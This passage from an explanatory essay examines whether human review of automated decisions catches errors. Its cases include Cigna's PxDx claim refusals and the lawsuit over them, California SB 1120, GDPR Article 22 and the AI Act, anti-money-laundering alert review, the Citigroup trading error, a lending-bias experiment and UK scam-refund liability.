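The system saved money because properly reviewing a claim before refusing it is expensive. Normally a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, and former executives put the cost of processing a refusal at up to a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Refusing a claim to save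 $135 loses money if the review costs $200, but saves money if a doctor signs refusals in batches.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Another former official who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that Cigna's legal department approved it. These accounts support the placement claim more strongly than anything in the hospital studies. If neither the law nor Cigna's own plan documents had called for a doctor, it is hard to see why the company would have paid one to sign off on refusals. This is an inference, since none of the former employees said it outright.

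Cigna disputes much of this account and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, its lawyers wrote that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. They said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and could reverse it on appeal. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that the review happens only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

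PxDx is evidence about people approving a computer's output rather than about modern AI, because its software matched codes against a list, which is much simpler than what a language model does. According to Cigna's own description of the review, the doctor saw mostly the same codes and policy that the software had already compared. If something in the patient's history justified an unusual test, she could not have learned of it from that screen, so an extra minute per claim would have made little difference.

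Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The case shows that a reviewer can have the patient's records and still uphold a mistaken refusal. But one case chosen by journalists can't show how many refusals were wrong, and nobody has published a detection rate for PxDx.

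### What the judge decided

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Drozd held that the plans' plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

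He also let a claim under California law go ahead. The state allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and no court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors took.

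Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. The remaining dispute is about who made the decisions. Cigna could lose it even if every refusal was correct, because compliance depends on whether a doctor read each file, not on whether the doctor decided correctly.

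Three of the six named plaintiffs couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that the system hadn't handled their bills. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the lead plaintiff. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Cigna had refused to pay $198 for an ultrasound that found a cyst on her ovary. Patients can't easily tell whether a person or a program turned them down, which makes this kind of rule hard to enforce.

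A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. By the time the parties filed the latest schedule later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed to spend October 2026 to March 2027 arguing over whether the two remaining plaintiffs can represent everyone whose claims PxDx refused. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

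### California tries again

California's rule about who may refuse care was already in force when its legislature took up SB 1120, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) explains. The law, enacted in September 2024, adds that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by saying that its system isn't AI.

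*California SB 1120* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation, requires the clinician to examine the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and her individual circumstances. Cigna's medical directors reportedly never opened this evidence. The law also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically and to let regulators inspect the software. But it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrongful refusals the clinicians catch.

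The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. Three insurers' associations opposed it unless the legislature removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval. Both sides had money at stake, since doctors get paid when insurers approve claims.

Other states passed differently worded versions in 2025. Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's Senate Bill 815 bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 only prevents AI from being the sole basis of a refusal, so an insurer might try to comply by adding a person's signature.

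If reviewers miss wrongful refusals, patients can still appeal, but few do. PBS News Hour reported from federal data that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected appeals against 5% of its PxDx refusals, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 without a second review.

Appeals often succeed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older Americans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of those appealed. In plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, the reversal rate that year was 44%. Neither figure is the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and insurers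 often reverse a refusal after receiving documents that the first reviewer didn't have. But a first reviewer whose refusals are reversed in four out of five appeals has probably been working without important evidence.

All of these laws concern refusals. In California, an insurer's software or a clerk may approve a request without a clinician seeing it. A wrongful approval wastes premiums and can expose a patient to a useless or harmful procedure, which Muney gave as one reason for building PxDx. Covering only refusals is defensible because insurers already have a reason to look for wrongful approvals, which lose them money, whereas wrongful refusals save them money. Requiring a human decision only for refusals can also help patients without anyone catching an error, because an insurer will pay for a test if a real review costs more. Drozd similarly wrote that requiring clinicians to review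 refusals makes it more likely that insurers will pay more claims.

### Decisions made "solely" by machine

European law addressed the problem earlier and more generally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

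A company has two ways to comply. It can let the machine decide and provide a person for those who complain, much as EU law requires human involvement when online platforms handle complaints about removed posts. Or it can put a person into every decision, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. If a token reviewer is enough, the second option is attractive. An employee spends only a second or two on each case, the company doesn't have to justify automation, and the customer has no right under Article 22 to contest the result. A company that breaches the article can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

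Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, when it found that Uber had used automated decisions to shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

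The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 closed off another version of the same route, in which the machine and the human belong to different companies. A lender had turned down a German woman after SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general outline. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

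The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was low. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the woman no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

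After SCHUFA, having a loan officer who nearly always follows the score no longer exempts the agency that produced it from the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. But the Court didn't define when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so a lender might try to prove its independence by showing how often its staff depart from it. That would be weak evidence of useful review, because staff who overrode one score in ten at random would look independent while making the decisions worse.

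### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The test under Article 22 is whether a human took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act also describes what the human must be able to do. This requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or price health insurance.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

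- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

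Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The deployer must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system in use, and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Victims must seek compensation under other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

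Together, the two articles require more than a person's sign-off on the final decision. The duties on input data and monitoring correspond to checkpoints where a person might catch faults that aren't visible in a single case. Nobody knows yet how regulators will enforce these duties, because the start dates have been pushed back. The text the European Parliament adopted in 2026 postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

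Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act's treatment of automation bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act requires the provider to enable the overseer to stay aware of the bias. But much of the bias comes from the system's design and the conditions of its use, and the deployer controls many of those conditions. They also ask how a regulator could prove that an overseer was insufficiently aware. They recommend that the technical standards that will add detail to the Act draw on research into how people work with AI, and that providers and deployers both be held responsible for the result.

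The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness isn't enough, since a course on AI didn't guarantee that physicians would correct faulty advice. A reviewer also needs time and independent evidence, and the Act sets no minimum for either. A regulator could read "necessary support" in Article 26 to include a manageable caseload, which would address the causes of the problem much more directly. It might instead accept a training certificate, which is easier to inspect.

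### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which. He also concluded that because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to shift the blame for failures to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification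 and the evidence to public review before going ahead.

The first finding is too sweeping if it means that reviewers always fail. Green compared the 41 policies with existing research on human judgment and didn't measure how reviewers performed under any of them. Yan's participants blocked most of an AI agent's unrequested actions, and radiologists working with an AI did well in the Swedish breast screening trial. The second finding needs only the weaker premise that lawmakers assume, without checking, that oversight works. PxDx fits the second finding well, because for years a doctor's signature helped make a system that refused claims in bulk look like medical review.

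### Reasons other than accuracy

Even if Green is right that a reviewer adds nothing to accuracy, there may be good reasons to want a human decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person in an automated process may have several jobs besides correcting errors, including protecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable for the outcome. They urge lawmakers to specify which job the person is meant to do, because someone equipped for one may be useless for another.

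The argument from dignity is that a serious decision about a person should come from a being who can understand what it means to that person. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a version of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to be judged, and that a machine can never stand in the defendant's place, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Aziz Huq is sceptical in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that human decision-makers can also be biased, opaque and careless, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. His objection is strong for a $350 blood test, where most patients probably just want the right answer, but weaker for a prison sentence.

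A right to be heard is easier to connect with catching errors, because someone who can explain her situation may supply a fact the software lacked, as van Terheyden tried to do. People also tend to value the chance to influence a decision, even if they lose. But the reviewer has to be reachable before the decision becomes final, and needs time to listen. The right therefore supports having a reviewer at the appeal stage, or a conversation before a refusal, but does little to justify a final sign-off by someone the affected person never meets.

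The remaining reason is that somebody should answer for the outcome. California requires insurers to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. This lets the doctor argue with a person who can change the decision, and may make that person more careful. Van Terheyden's refusal letter also gave the name of the medical director who refused 121,000 claims in two months. She could hardly have explained his case from memory, and there is no sign that she had any say over the list that decided it. The executives who wrote the list and the lawyers who approved it could have answered for it, but the letter didn't name them.

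## Do penalties put bank staff where errors are found?

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who ran little risk by refusing a claim too quickly, a bank takes a large risk when it dismisses a warning about money laundering. Money laundering means moving criminal money through accounts until it looks legitimate, and banks have a legal duty to watch for it. In October 2026, the US Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions Penalties* (2026). The bank admitted wilfully breaking the law. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time.

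Fines this large give banks a strong reason to employ reviewers. But they punish only one of the two mistakes a reviewer can make, and reviewers never see some of the laundering that leads to fines.

### From an alert to a report

A bank's monitoring software compares customers' transactions with patterns that suggest laundering. For example, American banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, so launderers often split a large sum into smaller deposits. If a customer deposits $9,500 in cash four times in a week, the software may raise an alert.

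An analyst then looks at the customer's account history and business, and the bank may ask him where the money came from. If he owns a busy restaurant, she may close the alert. If she can't explain the deposits, she passes the case on, and the bank may file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports for investigators. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) cites FinCEN's estimate that a compliance officer takes between half an hour and three hours to complete a report.

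The analyst is well placed to recognise a false alarm, because she can find out things about the customer that the software didn't consider. But when the software misses laundering, she gets no alert to review, so somebody would have to look for it in a sample of transactions that raised no alert. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America sets out a bank's wider duties, which include independent testing of its controls and continuing checks on customers. A bank therefore can't meet its obligations just by having an analyst approve or close each alert.

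The fines don't match what bank staff can see. Takáts explains that banks pay fines for failing to report transactions that later lead to a prosecution or look suspicious in hindsight, but not for reporting legal ones. American law also has a safe harbour, which protects banks from liability for their reports if they meet stated conditions, so a customer generally can't sue over a report. The customer will probably never hear of it anyway, because a bank may discuss the underlying transactions with him but must not reveal that the report exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). One false report that did become public concerned Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

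A bank can be penalized when an analyst closes an alert, but almost never when the analyst escalates it. This leads to what regulators call *defensive filing*, where a bank reports a transaction mainly to protect itself.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, but official figures don't show how many were needless. The best-known figures on alerts are older and come from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that campaigns for lighter rules. The 19 banks it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. That probably understates how many were useful, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

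### How more reports can carry less information

Takáts built a formal model based on the fable in which villagers stop listening to the boy who cried wolf. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of money laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering in a transaction that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

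In an invented example of the model, 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. It is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 legal ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080, one report in 12 concerns laundering, compared with one in 892 of the transactions it doesn't report. If the bank reports everything, one report in 100 concerns laundering, and the government knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

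In the model, the government does best when its effort on each transaction is proportional to the chance that the transaction is laundering. If the bank reports only high signals and the government uncovers 1% of the laundering among unreported transactions, it will uncover about 74% among the reported ones and prosecute 67 of the 100 cases overall. If the bank reports everything, the government spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes about nine.

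The bank will report a transaction with a low signal if

β × I × F > c,

where β is the chance that the transaction is laundering despite the low signal, I the chance that the government would uncover it, F the fine and c the cost of filing. In the example, β × I is one in 89,200. If filing costs $100, any fine above $8.92 million makes it cheaper to report everything. A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $1 per transaction, a fine below about $131,000 won't persuade the bank to monitor at all. Between those two amounts, the bank monitors every transaction and reports only the suspicious ones.

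Takáts proposes lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report, which would act as a penalty for false alarms. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of filing, so the fine could rise to $17.84 million before the bank began to report everything. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating harder. That raises the bank's chance of being caught, which has the same effect on the bank as a larger fine.

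The model assumes that the government learns from a report only that the bank was suspicious. Real reports also describe what happened, and investigators can search them by name or account number. Needless reports do less harm in a searchable database than in a pile that somebody has to read in full, so the loss of information is probably smaller than the model predicts.

Takáts found American evidence consistent with the model. Fines rose in the decade before 2006, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. But defensive filing isn't the only possible explanation for that fall, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

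Italian evidence is more encouraging about enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive. Italian banks may have been monitoring too little before the inspections. An inspector can also look at how a bank reviews its alerts, whereas a fine for a missed transaction depends on how one case turned out.

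### The American reforms

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce needless work by issuing guidance on suspicious activity reports. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, agencies release FAQ on suspicious activity reporting requirements* (2025), the guidance confirmed that the law doesn't require banks to document a decision not to file a report. Under the guidance, a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to document the decision.

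This makes closing an alert less work, which in Takáts's model should have much the same effect as making reports more expensive to file. But a bank that doesn't record its reasons will find it harder to learn from its mistakes, because an auditor who finds laundering in a closed case won't know whether the analyst misjudged the evidence or never looked at it.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform of the rules for banks' anti-money laundering programmes. In its fact sheet, FinCEN says the new rules would emphasise effectiveness over "mere technical compliance" and let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, banking regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first.

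FinCEN's rule isn't final. The public had until 9 June 2026 to comment on it, and the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October. The Federal Reserve's version would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

If regulators apply the rule as written, a bank will risk less by closing a weak alert, and could move analysts to customers who pose more risk. But the proposal has no equivalent of Takáts's reporting fee, so a bank would still lose only the time it takes to write a needless report. The Bank of America penalties may also make compliance departments doubt that regulators will treat their next missed case as isolated. American and European authorities had already switched from fixed rules to a "risk-based approach" to discourage useless reports,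 as dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* The Treasury is still trying to solve the problem, which suggests the switch wasn't enough.

### The trader and the 711 warnings

Too many warnings can also overwhelm a person who has strong reason to stop a mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The software was ordinary automation with fixed limits, not AI, but a person still had to approve or cancel what it was about to do.

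According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, one field on the trader's order screen should have shown the total value. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader checked only the faulty one.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft blocks", which the trader could override, and the rest were "hard blocks". The soft block for the size of the whole order showed only a message that its value couldn't be found because market data was missing. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more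 than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| | Share orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

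The trading system was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. By then, a leading index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The staff responsible for catching such problems were slower than the trader. The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. That desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

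The trader found the mistake in a separate system that showed the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader had dismissed the warnings but recognised the error within minutes of seeing this figure. Independent evidence evidently helped, but it may also have helped that this screen showed one surprising number instead of 711 messages. Information alone wasn't enough, since the final box had also shown a plainly impossible value.

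The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and its sister regulator, the PRA, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The trader's decision to override the warnings did not protect the firm. The FCA criticised the firm for slow monitoring and for a pop-up that let traders dismiss warnings without reading them. It also found that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but its London desk did not have one.

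The regulators gave the firm no credit for a signature or a click, so these fines are a counterexample to the fear that a firm can always use its reviewer as a defence. But the regulators acted after an error that the whole market could see. Nothing in the FCA's notice suggests that liability explains why London lacked the hard block. The firm had already lost $48 million when it added one, 11 days after the incident and two years before the fines.

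### Overruling a lending model

A loan officer reviewing an algorithm's recommendations has a harder task because the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. She may also need to notice unfairness, which a single application rarely reveals. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI, including when they knew it might discriminate.

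For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose between two loan applicants at a time. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a small sum, seen it triple, and decided how much to pay back. Each banker's pay depended on how much one of the chosen applicants had returned. The human resources staff chose whom to hire for a mental arithmetic test, and their pay depended on the score.

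The researchers randomly assigned participants to decide alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants who used it read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality had raised or lowered the grade.

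Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. So the reviewers did not stop the discrimination, although they had a warning and could see its source.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The overrides didn't remove the discrimination, and most participants would have earned more by always following either AI.

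Participants had a financial reason to pick the best performer but none to be fair, and nobody could sue them, so the experiment can't show how liability for discrimination would affect decisions. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for feedback on their decisions and clearer advice on when to override. A bank that faced penalties for discrimination might provide both, but it could also just tell staff to follow the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes.

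Studies of real lending suggest that human judgment helps when the lender knows something the model doesn't. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta report a randomised field experiment in which lenders who could adjust a model's credit recommendation with a slider made better decisions than lenders who had only the model. But in *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm working alone produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% fewer defaults than the human process. The algorithm's advantage was larger for complex loans, where one might have expected people to do better. It was also larger where staff had the strongest reasons to put their own interests before the lender's.

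Staff can also get around a model without overriding it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a European bank whose software decided on loans using data that loan officers typed in (*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, 2020). When an application failed, officers often changed the data and tried again, especially when the score was just below the pass mark. A reviewer could have spotted the problem by comparing the successive entries for the same customer, but not by looking only at the final score.

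## What changed when UK banks became liable for scams?

A bank pays for missed money laundering only if the authorities find it and build a case. Liability for authorised push payment (APP) scams is more automatic. In these scams, a fraudster persuades someone to make a bank transfer, for example by posing as the victim's bank or selling goods that don't exist. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to repay most victims, even if nobody at the bank did anything wrong.

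Making UK banks liable for scams is the closest thing to a real test of how shifting liability affects review. The reviewers check customers' payments, not an AI's output, though software often selects which payments they check.

### Two banks, two checkpoints

Two banks have a chance to stop a scam payment. The victim's bank can see that the payment is unusual for her and phone her about it. The receiving bank doesn't know the victim, but it opened the account the fraudster is using and can see money arrive from strangers and leave again. Such an account often belongs to a "mule", someone who moves stolen money for a criminal.

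Before October 2024, the bank receiving a scam payment had little financial reason to look for scams, because it generally paid nothing towards the victim's loss. Many major banks had signed a voluntary code, introduced in May 2019, that required the sending bank to repay victims unless an exception applied, such as the customer ignoring warnings. In 2023, banks that had signed returned 68% of the money their customers lost to scams, and other firms returned 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

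Under the new rule, the sending bank must repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between two accounts at the same bank.

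Suppose a victim loses £10,000 and gets all of it back if anyone has to repay her. The banks' shares change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that had signed the code | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Sending bank that hadn't | £0 | £5,000 |
| Receiving bank | £0 | £5,000 |

The rule therefore gave every bank a new reason to examine incoming money. It also gave banks outside the code a new reason to examine outgoing payments, but for banks that had signed it, the rule halved the cost of missing an outgoing scam. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Cost benefit analysis* (2023) predicted that both sending and receiving banks would improve their detection.

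### What the banks added

The regulator commissioned Frontier, an economics consultancy, to find out what changed. Frontier required 23 banks and payment firms to provide data. Together, these firms handle 95% of Faster Payments, the near-instant transfer system through which most of these scams pass. Frontier also held 25 interviews and received 15 responses to a voluntary survey.

For outgoing payments, 20 of the 23 firms reported expanding their own systems for monitoring transactions and profiling customers. About 15 changed their warnings, about 12 intervened more with customers, and eight began holding risky payments while they investigated. For incoming payments, firms mostly added software to spot mule accounts, and some tightened checks on people opening accounts or froze suspicious funds faster. Frontier used its own judgment to sort the firms' written answers into these categories,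 and calls the counts illustrative.

The interviews are better evidence that liability caused some of these changes. One large bank that had signed the code told Frontier Economics that it had already planned its changes to outgoing payments, but that the even split of refunds helped it justify a new system for monitoring incoming payments. Without the split, it might have addressed mule accounts eventually, but not while another major project was under way. A firm outside the code had expected its losses to rise to between £15 million and £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm called this exposure "the main driver behind the investment".

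These accounts support the placement claim, because the banks started looking harder where they had become liable. The numerical comparison is weaker evidence. Firms outside the code reported an average of about eight significant increases in activity, while firms that had signed reported about seven. Six of the 12 firms outside the code had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 signatories.

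Frontier doesn't split the new spending between people and software, so it's unclear how much went to staff review. Automated monitoring was the most common addition, but interviewees also described scam prevention as increasingly labour-intensive. About eight firms set up a new team or hired staff to deal with outgoing scams. One bank said it had 33 AI models that picked out transactions for its staff to discuss with customers.

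Staff have an advantage over on-screen warnings, because a victim who believes the fraudster's story may click past any warning. An employee can ask her questions the fraudster hasn't prepared her for. Banks call this "breaking the spell". It can take several calls, sometimes lasting hours, and some customers still insist on paying.

One large bank spent £3.6 million on fraud staff, increasing its capacity by 42%. It reported that in 2025 it detected 53% of attempted scams, by value, before the money left. The reported rise of 43% since 2021 implies a starting share of about 37%. Few organisations report anything this close to a detection rate, but the bank also bought new software, and the improvement began well before the rule.

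A firm outside the code increased the number of alerts it could send to investigators. Weekly alerts rose by 207%, and the value of fraud prevented rose by 193%. The value prevented per alert therefore fell by only about 5%, so the extra alerts seem to have been nearly as useful as the old ones. However, both firms reported their own results, and neither figure shows how many honest customers they stopped.

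### Did fewer people lose money?

Frontier compared the monthly value of scams before and after the rule with a regression, which in simplified form is

Y = α + β₁T + β₂P + summer adjustments + error.

Y is the value of scams in a month. T is 1 from January to September 2024, when banks knew the final policy and may have been preparing for it, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 from October 2024 onwards. The adjustments for June to September account for the summer peak in scams. The important number is β₂, the difference between the months after the rule began and April to December 2023.

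Frontier Economics estimated that difference as a fall of £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. With different transition dates or seasonal adjustments, the estimated fall ranged from £5.5 million to £7.7 million a month. Payments grew over the same period, so losses fell further as a share of the money people sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

The number of scam payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Most of that rise came from scams involving small sums, such as fake goods for sale. Some banks said fraudsters were getting victims to split large payments into small ones to avoid triggering alerts. One firm said its prevention of small, one-off scams was "almost non-existent" because alerts on them would overwhelm its staff.

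Every bank came under the rule at the same time, so there was no control group. Frontier relied partly on comparing banks with different records. The table shows how the value of scams changed relative to each bank's total payments.

| | Five banks with the highest rates in 2023 | Five banks with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming scam money | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or not at all |
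| Outgoing scam money | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

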